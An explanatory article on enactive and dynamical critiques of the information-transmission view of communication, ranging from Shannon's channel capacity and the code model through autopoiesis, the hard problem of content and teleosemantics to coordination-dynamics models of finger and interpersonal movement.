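# Enactive and dynamical critiques of communication as information transmission

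## What is the claim that communication transmits information?

Enactive and dynamical critiques of communication argue against the familiar view that a speaker puts a thought into words and sends them to a hearer, who understands by getting the same thought back out. The critics, who come from philosophy of mind, cognitive science and the study of how moving bodies coordinate, hold that much of what people mean takes shape while they interact, so often no finished message exists beforehand to send. Later writers often conflate the two sources of the familiar view, a mathematical theory of telegraph and telephone signals from the 1940s and a much older idea about words and thoughts.

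### Shannon's model

Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, set out the mathematical theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), which divides a communication system into five parts. An information source produces a message. A transmitter, or encoder, turns the message into a signal. A channel, such as a pair of wires or a band of radio frequencies, carries the signal, and noise may alter it on the way. A receiver, or decoder, reverses the transmitter's operation and rebuilds the message. The destination is the person or machine that receives the message.

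Shannon granted that messages often have meaning but set it aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". A telegraph line must be able to carry any telegram someone might send, so its design depends on how many messages are possible and how probable each one is. Information in this sense is the uncertainty that choosing one message removes. A choice among sixteen equally likely messages carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits. When the probabilities differ, the average information per message is the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p.

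Suppose a noisy channel carries only 0s and 1s and flips each symbol with a probability of 10%. If the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often, each symbol carries one bit when it is sent. Shannon showed that less than 0.9 bits per symbol gets through, even though nine symbols in ten arrive intact, because the receiver does not know which ones were flipped. If the fraction of intact symbols measured the information transmitted, a channel that flipped half its symbols would transmit half a bit per symbol, although the receiver could do as well by ignoring the channel and tossing a coin.

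The right correction is to subtract the uncertainty about the sent symbol that remains once the receiver has seen the received one. If a 1 arrives, the probability is 0.9 that the sender sent a 1 and 0.1 that the sender sent a 0. The remaining uncertainty is

H(0.1) = −(0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9) ≈ 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits,

and the channel therefore carries 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits per symbol. No other mix of 0s and 1s does better, so 0.53 is also the channel's capacity, the most it can carry. The loss is steep even when errors are rare. In Shannon's own example a line sends 1,000 binary symbols a second with one error in a hundred, and it transmits 919 bits a second where a naive count gives 990.

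The quantity in this calculation now goes by the name of mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable, Y, reduces uncertainty about another, X. It is symmetric, so knowing the sent symbol reduces uncertainty about the received one by exactly as much as the reverse. The number alone therefore does not show which end was the sender.

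Capacity matters because Shannon also proved that at any rate below it, suitable codes make errors as rare as one likes. MacKay (2003), in a textbook on information theory, illustrates this with disk drives that corrupt a tenth of the bits they store. Building one drive with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ by keeping copies and taking a majority vote would require about sixty of them. By Shannon's theorem, two drives can achieve the same reliability, because using two to store one drive's worth of data gives a rate of one half, below the capacity of 0.53, although the drives might have to be very large. The codes work by adding structure that both ends know, and decoding relies on that structure. *Source codes in human communication* (2019) describes an information-theoretic decoder as using a common code to distinguish the message a speaker sent from those the speaker might have sent. This is different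 from recovering what the speaker meant.

### From telephone lines to conversation

A year later, *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949) extended Shannon's model to human conversation. The book reprints Shannon's paper with an essay by Warren Weaver, a mathematician and science administrator. Weaver applied Shannon's diagram to speech, with the speaker's brain as the information source, the vocal system as the transmitter, air as the channel, the ear and its nerve as the receiver, and the hearer's brain as the destination. He then sorted the problems of communication into three levels. Level A, the technical problem, is how accurately the symbols arrive. Level B, the semantic problem, is how closely the receiver's interpretation matches the meaning the sender intended. Level C, the effectiveness problem, is whether the received meaning changes conduct in the way the sender wanted.

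Weaver knew that Shannon's theory dealt only with Level A, and warned readers not to confuse information with meaning. If someone has to choose between sending the text of the King James Bible and sending the word "Yes", and both are equally likely, the choice carries one bit of information whichever they send. Weaver still expected the diagram to extend to meaning with "minor additions". One was a "semantic receiver" between the engineering receiver and the destination, which would decode the message a second time. Another was a source of "semantic noise", which would distort meanings. He offered this extension as a hunch, and nothing in the mathematics supports it. An example in the same essay shows the problem. If Mr. Y asks in Polish whether Mr. X understands, and Mr. X answers in Japanese that he does, the answer doesn't establish that he understood, and neither would more talk of the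 same kind.

Liversidge (1987), in a profile of Shannon, describes professors short of mathematical models rushing to adapt the theory to linguistics, sociology, music and even landscape gardening. Shannon (1956), in *The Bandwagon*, warned researchers in other fields that the theory's core was a branch of mathematics aimed in a very specific direction, and that applying it elsewhere would take slow experimental work, not just a translation of words. Shannon wrote that whether a human being ever acts like an ideal decoder is "an experimental and not a mathematical fact". The idea of people as encoders and decoders spread anyway. Wilbur Schramm, an early theorist of mass communication, described a sender who encodes an idea into signs and a receiver who decodes the signs back into the idea, with errors where the two lack a shared field of experience. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication*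 (2025), a proposal for chat software in which language-model agents mediate between two people, still presents Shannon, Weaver and Schramm together as the traditional account of communication.

The diagram leaves out what a sender is doing with a message. Suppose Anna texts "It's cold in here" to a guest who is in the same room, next to an open window. Every character arrives, so the transmission is perfect at Level A. The guest may still wonder whether Anna is remarking on the weather, complaining about the landlord or asking for someone to shut the window. Linguists call this the force of an utterance, and different words can also have the same force. *Language as action*, a University of Edinburgh teaching page on pragmatics (the study of what people mean and do by their words in a context), lists "I'm cold", "Can you close the window?" and "Did you forget the window?" as ways of making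 the same request.

The ambiguity can also be measured in bits. Suppose that Anna uses this sentence as a request half the time and as a remark the other half, and that the guest has only the words to go on. Then the guest has no uncertainty about the words but one bit of uncertainty about their force. A better channel cannot supply that bit, because the words never contained it. The guest gets it, if at all, from the open window, Anna's hunched shoulders, or knowing who in this household usually asks whom for things.

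### The code model and its first critics

In *Relevance* (1986), the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson called the view behind Weaver's diagram the code model, a name it has kept. According to this model, people communicate by encoding and decoding messages. A code pairs messages, which are internal to the communicators, with signals, which are changes in the outside world. Only the signals can travel between people. On this account, communication is guaranteed to succeed if both parties have the same code, their equipment works and there is no noise. Sperber and Wilson traced the idea back to Aristotle's remark that spoken sounds are symbols of affections in the soul, and to the seventeenth-century Port-Royal grammar, which defined words as signs that people use to express their thoughts.

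Everyday English expresses the same idea. Reddy (1979), in *The conduit metaphor*, argued that most English phrases about communication present language as a conduit, with ideas as objects, words as containers, and communication as sending the containers across. People "put thoughts into words" and "get ideas across". Reddy thought the metaphor was harmful. As the linguist Grady recounts, he worried that it gives too much responsibility to the speaker and too little to the listener, who only has to unpack the words. Not every linguist blames the metaphor for failed communication, and Nasiadka, in *Is the Conduit Metaphor a Really Wrong Metaphor*, defends it. The metaphor is also weak evidence of what its users believe, since people say that the sun rises while knowing that the Earth turns. But Sperber and Wilson, in *Remarks on relevance theory and the social sciences*, judged that most social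 scientists accepted the code model, explicitly or implicitly.

Their case against the code model starts from the gap between sentences and the thoughts they express. "I'll come tomorrow" expresses a different thought depending on who says it and on what day. "Jones has bought the *Times*" may be about a copy of the newspaper or about the company. The code model can handle "I" and "tomorrow" with extra rules that replace "I" with the speaker and "tomorrow" with the day after the utterance. But no such rule picks out the man in "He's got egg on his tie", because many men fit.

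The defender might answer that hearers fill such gaps by inference, and that this inference can count as decoding if both parties apply the same rules to the same premises. Sperber and Wilson reply that speaker and hearer would then need to know which premises they share. They borrow an example from the psycholinguists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall. Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that *A Day at the Races* is on at the Roxy. A later edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Bob sees the correction and circles it. Ann later sees the circle, but Bob does not know that she has. When Ann asks whether Bob has seen the film showing tonight, both know which film is showing, but Bob cannot be certain which one she means. He would have to know that she knows, and know that she knows that he knows, and so on without end. Nobody works through such a series in the second it takes to understand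 a question. Sperber and Wilson conclude that conversation is not guaranteed to succeed, and that a theory requiring such a guarantee is wrong. For example, a guest who wants coffee may say "Coffee would keep me awake", and the host may hear every word clearly but take it for a refusal.

Sperber and Wilson's alternative builds on the work of the philosopher Paul Grice. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) distinguishes the sense in which spots mean measles from the sense in which a person means something. Spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. What a person means can be false, and it depends on an intention. Roughly, a person means something by an utterance if they intend it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. Sperber and Wilson illustrate this with a sore throat. Mary can inform Peter that she has one by letting him hear her hoarse voice,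 which is direct evidence. In June she cannot give him direct evidence of the sore throat she had at Christmas, but she can tell him about it. Telling him is evidence that she intends to inform him of it, which is enough if he trusts her.

In the inferential model, the communicator gives evidence of what she means, partly through her words, and the hearer infers her meaning from it. Sperber and Wilson's version, relevance theory, adds an account of how the hearer chooses among possible interpretations. They argue that human cognition tends towards the greatest effect for the least processing effort, and that anyone who claims another person's attention implies that what follows will be worth it. The hearer can rely on that expectation when interpreting what is said. Sperber and Wilson still regard a grammar as a code that pairs sounds with sentence meanings, and they accept that decoding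 a sentence gives the hearer something to reason from, but they argue that decoding alone is not enough to work out what the communicator means.

### Three claims in one

Students of pragmatics had dropped one meaning of "communication transmits information" well before the enactive critique began. The phrase has at least two other meanings, and an argument against one may not apply to the others.

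The *descriptive* claim is that information measures can describe communication. An observer treats two people's behaviour as two variables and measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This doesn't assume any explanation of how the two are connected. For example, two neighbours' umbrella use shares a good deal of mutual information because the same rain falls on both, even though neither has signalled anything.

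The *mechanistic* claim is that communication works by encoding and decoding: a process in the speaker maps a content onto a signal, and a process in the hearer maps the signal back to the content. Shannon's warning about ideal decoders applies to this claim, which needs evidence about people that the mathematics cannot provide. The claim may be true of some kinds of communication and false of others. Sperber and Wilson accept it for honey bees, whose dances encode the location of nectar, and for the grammatical part of human speech.

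The *constitutive* claim is that successful communication consists in the hearer ending up with the content the speaker had. Weaver's Level B builds this in, since it measures success by the match with an intended meaning. The inferential model gives a different account of how the hearer gets that content, but largely keeps the same standard of success. For Sperber and Wilson, communication succeeds when hearers infer the speaker's meaning, though they require only similar thoughts, not identical ones. An opponent of the constitutive claim therefore disagrees with Grice as well as Weaver, and cannot refute the claim by pointing out that hearers infer a lot, since Grice's followers already accept that.

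After Anna speaks, her guest gets up and shuts the window. The descriptive question is how reliably people in that house shut the window after hearing her sentence, and it can be answered in bits. The mechanistic question is whether the guest decoded a request or inferred one. The constitutive question is whether Anna had a settled request in mind for the guest to get right, or had not quite decided that she was asking until she saw the guest stand up.

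Two overlapping camps press that last possibility. Enactivists hold that a mind consists in a living being's active dealings with its surroundings, which matter to it because its continued existence is at stake. Their main target is the constitutive claim. Their central figures on communication, Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo, proposed in 2007 that people in an interaction make sense of things partly together. *Enaction for QBists* (2024), which introduces enactive ideas to adherents of one interpretation of quantum mechanics, says that enactivists see people negotiating new meanings in interaction where others see a message passing between individuals. The dynamical critics start from the mathematics of systems that change over time. They treat two people in conversation as coupled, each continuously affecting how the other changes, and look for signs that the pair's behaviour does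 not divide into one person's contribution plus the other's. They mostly dispute the mechanistic claim, and their case depends far more on measurement than the enactivists' does.

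## Why do enactivists say meaning cannot be transmitted?

The enactivist argument against transmission grew out of research on colour vision. In the late 1950s Humberto Maturana, a Chilean biologist, and his co-authors studied the frog's eye and described cells in its retina as detectors of prey and enemies. They assumed that an animal receives information from the world and uses it to compute what to do. In the introduction to Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), Maturana recalls that this assumption failed when he turned to colour in 1964. Many different mixtures of light look the same, and he could not explain the colours people see by mapping light onto activity in the nervous system. He had more success comparing retinal activity with the colours people experience. He concluded that light only triggers activity in the nervous system, and that the nervous system itself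 determines the form of that activity. The enactivist argument about communication applies the same conclusion to words.

### Living systems as self-producing

Maturana and Francisco Varela, a fellow Chilean biologist, wanted to know what all living things have in common. Their answer was autopoiesis, a word Maturana made from the Greek for "self" and "produce". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, which keep the network running and mark the system off from its surroundings as a distinct unit. A cell is autopoietic because its enzymes make the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together so that they can go on working. A car is not autopoietic because it doesn't produce its own parts. A crystal isn't either, because it is an arrangement of parts and not a process that keeps producing them.

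Maturana (1978) argues in *Biology of Language* that an outside event triggers a change in such a system but does not specify the change. The system's structure, meaning its actual parts and their relations at that moment, determines which change follows and which events can affect the system at all. Suppose that Anna says "It's cold in here" to a friend, to a visitor who speaks no English, and to a cat. The sound is the same each time, but the friend shuts the window, the visitor smiles politely and the cat does nothing.

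Maturana supports this with an argument about what observers can tell apart. He calls an interaction *instructive* if whatever acts on a system determines the state the system ends up in. If the same thing acted on two systems open to instruction, both would end up in the same state. Observers tell systems apart by their different responses to the same treatment, so they could not tell these two apart. But observers do tell systems apart, so Maturana concludes that instructive interactions do not occur, and that describing an interaction as a transfer of information is "at best, metaphorical".

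### Communication without a tube

If nothing can instruct a living system, then something else must explain how people understand each other. Maturana's explanation is structural coupling. An animal with a changeable nervous system responds to events differently depending on its past. When two such animals meet repeatedly, each is part of the other's surroundings, so changes in each shape changes in the other until their behaviour interlocks. Maturana calls the resulting set of behaviours a consensual domain. The behaviours are arbitrary, since another sound or gesture could have played the same part. Language arises when the animals apply this coordination to itself, so that they can talk about what they say.

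Maturana and Varela later defined communication as the coordinated behaviour that members of a social group trigger in one another. According to Beeson's *Information in Organisations*, they reject the idea that information passes along a pipe and determines behaviour at the far end. They call this idea the "metaphor of the tube" (Whitaker, 2003, *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*), and they point out that saying something does not make anyone listen.

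Maturana goes further in the essay that forms the first half of his book with Varela. He writes that no thought passes from speaker to listener, and that the listener "creates information by reducing his uncertainty". His example is the sentence "They are flying planes", which could be about pilots or about objects in the sky. A linguist who overhears it finds it ambiguous, but the people in the conversation do not, because the state each of them is already in determines how they take it. They may still take it differently from each other. Maturana thinks speakers overlook this because they tacitly assume the listener is just like them, and are then surprised by misunderstandings.

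He also argues from the origin of language. If words work by denoting things, people must first agree on what each word denotes, and they cannot agree without communicating, so communication cannot have started with denotation. This is a good argument against the view that codes came first, but it doesn't show that people who already have a code can't use it to denote things.

### Radios have structures too

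Even if a receiver's structure determines a signal's effect, something about the sender can still reach the receiver. The same radio waves reach a radio tuned to the news, a radio tuned to a music station and a toaster. Each responds according to its own structure, but the news radio still reproduces the newsreader's words.

A receiver's response can be written as Y = f(X, S), where X is the signal and S is the receiver's structure. Maturana's argument shows that Y depends on S. Transmission only requires that Y also depend on X, which the argument does not rule out.

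Suppose Anna puts a red magnet on the fridge on half the days, to show that the milk has run out, and a green one on the other half. Half of her flatmates have learned this code, and the other half have learned it backwards, so they buy milk when the magnet is green. An observer who sees a flatmate come home with milk can't infer anything about the magnet's colour without knowing which code that flatmate learned, so the mutual information between the colour X and the purchase Y is I(X;Y) = 0. An observer who knows the flatmate's code S can work out the colour with certainty, so I(X;Y|S) = 1 bit. The receiver's structure determines what the response reveals about the signal, but it does not prevent transmission.

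In *Biology of Language*, Maturana says that communication occurs when sender and receiver match, so that each state of the sender triggers a single state in the receiver. An engineer designs this match into a system, while people develop it through a history of coupling. He calls communication "trivial" once the match exists, and uses "conversation" for the earlier stage, when people do not yet match and change each other until they do. In their book, Maturana and Varela also accept talk of transmission for systems whose designer made the sender and receiver alike, but reject it for natural languages, in which the listener is never identical to the speaker.

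An argument about living systems in general can't settle whether people who share a language match closely enough for decoding to work. Shannon's decoder needs a code that both ends know, so a defender of the code model can accept everything Maturana says about matching and add that people come to match by growing up in a speech community.

Another of Maturana's illustrations has a similar weakness. A pilot who lands in fog using only instruments is puzzled when friends praise the landing, because all the pilot did was keep some readings in a certain sequence. Maturana means that a nervous system is like this pilot, and that flights and landings exist only for outside observers. But the plane lands safely because its readings vary with its height and heading, and Maturana himself says that there is a flight only if the plane's structure matches its surroundings. The friends know about both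 the plane and the ground, so they can explain better than the pilot why this sequence of readings led to a safe landing.

### From self-production to sense-making

Later enactivists kept Maturana's starting point but wanted it to explain meaning, which he had treated as something an observer ascribes. Cuffari, Di Paolo and De Jaegher (2014), in *From participatory sense-making to language*, object that language on his account is "skin-deep". He describes it as interlocking behaviour that an observer sees, and separates it from the processes that keep an organism alive, so his account doesn't explain what a word means to the person who hears it.

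Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch named the newer approach in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), which argues that a creature's perceptions and the world it perceives take shape together through what it does. Thompson, in *Mind in Life* (2007), and Ezequiel Di Paolo, in a 2005 paper on autopoiesis and agency, connected this idea to the organism's stake in its own survival. De Jaegher and Di Paolo's *Participatory Sense-Making* (2007) gives the definitions, which a bacterium can illustrate.

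An *autonomous* system consists of several processes that actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions. The definition has two parts:

- *Operational closure* means that every process in the system depends on at least one other process in the system. The bacterium's metabolism makes its membrane, and the membrane holds the metabolism together. This doesn't mean isolation, since the bacterium also needs sugar from outside. Whitaker complains that critics of Maturana and Varela often misread closure in this way.
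- *Precariousness* means that the processes would run down without the network, even if physical conditions were otherwise the same. Enzymes taken out of the bacterium break down, and nothing replaces them. A pebble, by contrast, lasts without doing anything.

Such a system has something to lose, which gives it a point of view from which some things are good and others bad. Di Paolo's 2005 paper argues that self-production alone is not enough for this, because a system either keeps producing itself or stops, so no state short of death is worse than another. An organism has better and worse states only if it can also respond when it drifts towards its limits, an ability he calls adaptivity.

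In sense-making, an autonomous system relates to its surroundings according to what matters to its own continuation. Many bacteria swim in straight runs broken by random tumbles, and they drift towards sugar because they tumble less often when its concentration is rising. The sugar would exist without the bacterium but, as Thompson points out, it is food only in relation to something whose metabolism can use it. In the same way, oxygen keeps some bacteria alive and kills others.

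This gives the enactivists a better argument about communication than Maturana's. If an event's meaning is a relation between the event and what matters to a particular organism, then the event doesn't contain the meaning and can't carry it anywhere. Anna's sentence can cross the room, but the relation between that sentence and her guest's concerns exists only once the guest hears it.

One weak point in the argument is that two organisms can have the same relation to something. Every hungry bacterium of the same species relates to sugar in the same way, and two people with similar bodies, habits and histories may relate to a sentence in much the same way. So even if meaning depends on the hearer, the hearer's meaning may still match the speaker's.

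The other is how different conversation is from what bacteria do. Most of what Anna says has no bearing on her survival. Cuffari and colleagues quote critics who say that language does not reduce to biological sense-making, and others who ask how anyone could mean something they are not coupled to, such as an absent friend. They reply to the second group that enactivists never equated meaning with coupling, which is only one element in sense-making, and that the surroundings people couple with are already full of language. Enactivists explain how meanings go beyond survival by appealing to further kinds of autonomy, in habits of movement and in interactions themselves, each with its own norms. It is much less clear whether a habit is precarious and closed in the sense that a cell is.

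### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who are also enactivists, argue against transmission without relying on what it takes to be alive. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) they accept the common idea that one state carries information about another if the two reliably vary together. Tree rings, for example, carry information about a tree's age because their number varies with it. But beliefs and statements have *content*, meaning that they represent things as being a certain way and so can be true or false. The belief that a tree is forty years old is false if the tree is forty-one, but the rings themselves cannot be false. In a drought some trees grow two rings in one year, which specialists call "false rings", but there is no error until someone counts them and gets the age wrong.

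Covariation is therefore not content, and a theory that starts from covariation has to explain what turns it into content. Hutto and Myin call this the hard problem of content. They think nobody has solved it, and that the simplest kinds of perceiving and acting involve no content.

Maturana's argument depends on how receivers work, whereas this one depends on what it takes to have content, so it applies to radios as much as to bacteria. It is also more limited. Hutto and Myin allow that people who have mastered a language have thoughts with content, which leaves room for one adult to tell another something. They deny that this happens at every level, for example that cells in the retina tell the brain about the world. They also criticise other enactivists for describing simple organisms as creators of meaning, because they think this amounts to saying that those organisms have content.

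### The reply from biological function

The philosopher Ruth Millikan offers the best-known solution to the problem. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and later papers, she derives a signal's content from what the signal is for. A trait's biological function is the effect it had in an organism's ancestors that explains why the trait was passed on. A heart's function is to pump blood, even if it is too diseased to do so.

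Millikan's favourite example is the beaver, which slaps the water with its tail when it senses danger, sending nearby beavers into hiding. Hiding has helped beavers only when there was danger, so the splash means danger, and a splash without danger is false. The splash could still mean danger even if most splashes were false alarms, as long as hiding on the remaining occasions saved enough beavers to keep the practice going. Covariation alone cannot explain this, since a signal that is usually wrong varies only weakly with what it is about.

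Maturana says that the receiver's structure determines a signal's effect, and Millikan agrees that the receiver's use of a signal determines its content. But on her theory, evolution shaped the sending and receiving together, so the splash has the same content for both beavers, and one can pass that content to the other.

Enactivists can reply with Maturana and Varela's view that purposes and functions belong to an observer's description, not to the system. Maturana adds that history explains how an organism came to have its structure but plays no part in how that structure works now. Millikan can accept this point about history. She claims only that the past determines what counts as a beaver getting it right, just as it determines which hearts count as defective, and not that past beavers make present ones hide.

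The later enactivists cannot say that purposes exist only for observers, because on their view an organism has purposes of its own. Scientists usually avoid explaining nature in terms of purpose and value, and Villalobos and Ward, in *Living systems*, compare the two schools, which disagree about whether living things are an exception. Later enactivists think they are, but they ground purposes in what an organism is doing now to stay alive, not in what its ancestors did. An exact copy of a bacterium assembled by chance would have no ancestors and so, for Millikan, no functions, but sugar would still be food for it.

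The example has some force, but other cases are awkward for enactivists. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. The sting fails by the standard of the bee's own survival but succeeds by the standard of biological function, because it protects the colony. An enactivist can answer that the colony is also an autonomous system. That may be right, but then what matters to the bee no longer determines what its behaviour is for.

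Hutto and Myin accept much of Millikan's biology but reject her conclusion. They think functions explain why an organism's behaviour is directed at certain things, but not how it represents them as being one way rather than another. Frogs snap at flies and at other small dark moving objects. In the ponds where frogs evolved, most such objects were flies, so natural selection would have favoured the same snapping whether the frog's visual signal meant "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". Hutto and Myin conclude that it means none of these. Millikan would choose "food", because food is what the frog's digestive system needs for the snap to do any good. Even if the choice stays open, the signal could still have a vague content. Hutto and Myin also need to explain where content comes from, and in *Evolving Enactivism* (2017) they say it arose with shared social practices, which have public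 standards of correctness. If so, their argument against the idea that people pass contents to one another is weakest for ordinary adult conversation.

### How much of the transmission view is left

None of this affects the descriptive claim. Maturana himself says an observer can describe any interaction as communication, though he thinks doing so explains nothing. Hutto and Myin base their argument on covariation being real.

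A weaker form of the mechanistic claim still holds. A signal cannot have its effect without a suitable receiver, so anyone who says that people decode messages must also explain how speaker and hearer came to match. Natural selection explains the match in beavers. In people, learning would have to explain it, and no argument from the nature of life shows that learning does not.

Enactivists most want to overturn the constitutive claim, and the idea of sense-making gives them some support. If what a sentence means to someone depends on what matters to them, successful communication cannot consist in moving the same item from one head to another. But Sperber and Wilson already require only that the hearer's thought resemble the speaker's, and two people's ways of making sense can resemble each other. The enactivists' more distinctive objection is that the speaker often had no settled thought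 for the hearer's to resemble, and facts about cells or beavers don't bear on that objection.

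## How can systems coordinate without messages?

Dynamical theorists of mind start with things even simpler than cells, such as steam engines and wagging fingers, to show that two systems can coordinate without either one encoding a message for the other. If people do the same, encoding and decoding is not the only way to explain human coordination.

### State, attractor and coupling

Port (2002), in *The Dynamical Systems Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*, defines a dynamical system as a set of quantities that change together in real time because they influence one another. A cooling cup of coffee is about the simplest case. Its *state* at any moment is its temperature, T. Its *rate of change* depends on how much hotter it is than the room:

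dT/dt = −r(T − R),

where R is the room's temperature and r reflects how easily the cup loses heat. If R is 20°C and r is 0.1 per minute, the coffee cools by 6 degrees a minute when it is at 80°C and by 3 degrees a minute when it is at 50°C. At 20°C it stops changing. Iced coffee in the same room warms up to 20°C, so that temperature is an *attractor*, a state that the system approaches from nearby states and returns to after a small disturbance. R and r are *parameters*, which shape the change but stay constant in this model.

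Now suppose someone puts the cup in a small sealed box. The coffee warms the air while the air cools the coffee, so R is no longer constant. The coffee and the air are *coupled*, because each continuously affects how the other changes.

Port describes a model of reaching that uses the same ideas. It treats the arm as a heavily damped spring with an adjustable resting position. If the resting position is set to the target, the arm settles there from any starting point, even if something knocks it on the way. The model doesn't need a stored or calculated path.

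### Two ways to govern an engine

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made a steam engine the standard example in this debate. *What else could it be?* (2010), a psychologist's blog post, summarises his 1995 argument. An engine's flywheel speeds up when the steam pressure rises or the load falls, but machinery needs a steady speed. A computing governor would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction, adjust the steam valve and repeat. One part of the governor would encode the speed as a number for another part to use, much as in the code model.

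James Watt's centrifugal governor does the job differently. The flywheel turns a spindle that carries two hinged arms with a metal ball at the end of each. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage closes the valve. The engine then slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again. The angle θ of the arms obeys

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − c dθ/dt,

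where ω is the engine's speed, n the gearing, g gravity, l the length of the arms and c the friction at the hinges. The first term lifts the arms, the second pulls them down and the third slows them. The engine's speed appears in the equation for the arms, and the arm angle affects the engine's speed through the valve, so the two are coupled.

Van Gelder concluded that the centrifugal governor works without representations, and that cognition might too. Tonneau recounts an objection by the philosopher William Bechtel, who argued that the arm angle represents the engine's speed because it varies with the speed and the valve's opening depends on it. Van Gelder had anticipated this objection, and answered that angle and speed match only once the system has settled. Setting the rates of change to zero gives the settled angle, cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). With half-metre arms, a spindle turning steadily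 at 5 radians per second holds them at about 38°, and one turning at 6 holds them at about 57°. While the speed is changing, the arms lag behind, so the same angle can occur at different speeds. But a thermometer also lags behind the temperature, and few would deny that its reading represents the temperature.

*Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) reinterprets the governor using active inference, a theory in which systems act to fulfil predictions from a model of what causes their inputs. If even this device can be described this way, its equations aren't enough to determine whether it has representations. The example still shows that a system can regulate something without a separate step of measuring, encoding and calculating.

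### The mathematics of two fingers

The best-known dynamical model of behaviour describes a finger-movement task. Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, explain that Scott Kelso asked people to wag both index fingers in anti-phase, one bending while the other straightened, and to speed up gradually. At a certain speed, their fingers switched unintentionally to in-phase movement, bending and straightening together. People who started in phase did not switch, whether they sped up or slowed down.

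Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz modelled this in 1985 with a single variable, φ, the difference in phase between the two fingers. In-phase movement is φ = 0 and anti-phase movement is φ = π, or 180°. They described the pull towards each pattern with a potential,

V(φ) = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ,

which works like a landscape in which φ rolls downhill. Valleys are attractors. The ratio b/a is large when the fingers move slowly and small when they move fast. The rate of change is the downhill slope:

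dφ/dt = −dV/dφ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

At φ = 0 and φ = π both sines are zero, so φ does not change. To find out whether each point is a valley or a hilltop, take the second derivative, which is positive in a valley:

d²V/dφ² = a cos φ + 4b cos 2φ.

At φ = 0 this equals a + 4b, which is always positive because a and b are both positive, so in-phase movement is always stable. At φ = π, cos φ is −1 and cos 2φ is 1, which gives 4b − a, so anti-phase movement is stable only if b/a is greater than 1/4.

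With a fixed at 1, if b = 1, as in slow movement, the second derivative at φ = π is 3, so anti-phase is a valley. It is shallower than the in-phase valley, since V is 0 at φ = π and −2 at φ = 0. If b = 0.2, as in fast movement, the second derivative is −0.2, so anti-phase is a hilltop and any small disturbance sends the fingers towards in-phase. When they slow down again, the anti-phase valley reappears, but the fingers stay in the deeper in-phase valley. This dependence on the direction of change is called *hysteresis*.

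The model also predicts, without any added assumption, that people about to switch should take longer to recover from a nudge and that their timing should become more erratic. Near φ = π, a small disturbance grows or shrinks in proportion to e^((a − 4b)t). With a = 1, it shrinks as e^(−3t) when b = 1 but only as e^(−0.2t) when b = 0.3, fifteen times slower. Fuchs and Kelso contrast this with the idea that the brain stores a program for each pattern and swaps programs above a certain speed, as an automatic gearbox changes gear. That idea gives no reason to expect slow recovery just before the switch, which experimenters have repeatedly found.

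The single equation for φ simplifies a fuller model of two coupled oscillators, one for each finger. Avitabile, Słowiński and colleagues point out in *Beyond in-phase and anti-phase coordination in a model of joint action* that the reduction relies on approximations, including the assumption that the size of the movements changes only slowly.

### An adult and a child out walking

Fingers on one person's two hands have nearly the same natural rhythm, but two people often do not. Kelso's example is an adult walking beside a small child, whose shorter legs naturally step faster. To represent the mismatch, modellers add the difference δ between the two natural rates to the equation:

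dφ/dt = δ − a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

Let φ be the child's phase minus the adult's, and set b = 0 for simplicity. If the mismatch δ is smaller than the coupling strength a, the coupling cancels the mismatch at some phase difference, and the two walk at the same rate with a constant lag. If a = 1 and δ = 1.1, in radians per second, no phase difference cancels the mismatch, so the model has no attractor. φ then drifts unevenly, at 0.1 radians per second where sin φ = 1 and at 2.1 where sin φ = −1. The walkers almost lock together for a while, then the child takes an extra stride and the cycle starts again. A full cycle takes nearly 14 seconds, compared with less than 6 if the walkers ignored each other.

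Coordination that comes and goes in this way is called *relative coordination*. The walkers influence each other without ever locking together. *When two become one*, a research poster on walking in pairs, describes footsteps that adjust to each other only at times. In its experiment, some pairs had similar natural step rates and others different ones, which changes δ. Every pair walked both side by side and hand in hand, which should change the coupling strength.

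### Two people who can see each other

Two people can coordinate their movements without a physical connection like the nerves and muscles that link one person's hands. Oullier and Kelso (2009), in *Social Coordination, from the Perspective of Coordination Dynamics*, review experiments in which only sight connects people. In one, Schmidt, Carello and Turvey asked two people sitting side by side to swing their legs in phase or in anti-phase while a metronome sped up. The pairs switched from anti-phase to in-phase and showed hysteresis, as one person's fingers do. But the pairs were trying to coordinate, and Oullier and Kelso note that each person might have been using the other as a second metronome.

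Schmidt and O'Brien (1997), in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Unintended Interpersonal Coordination*, removed that goal. Ten pairs of people swung hand-held pendulums. They could see each other's movements but had no reason to coordinate them. Their movements still became more closely related, and the phase difference was mostly near 0° or 180°, the two attractors in the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model. If the partners had been independent, every phase difference would have been about equally common. The partners were drawn towards the attractors without staying locked there, which looks more like the adult and child than like one person's fingers.

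In a later series of experiments by Oullier, Kelso and colleagues, two people facing each other moved their index fingers, each at a comfortable pace, with no instructions about the other person. With their eyes closed, they drifted in and out of step. When they opened their eyes, they soon moved in phase, and when they closed them again, their movements drifted out of phase. A related study replaced one partner with a computer-generated hand moving at a slightly different rate from the participant's. The hand could not adjust to the participant, so the two were not coupled, which may be why people synchronised with it less reliably.

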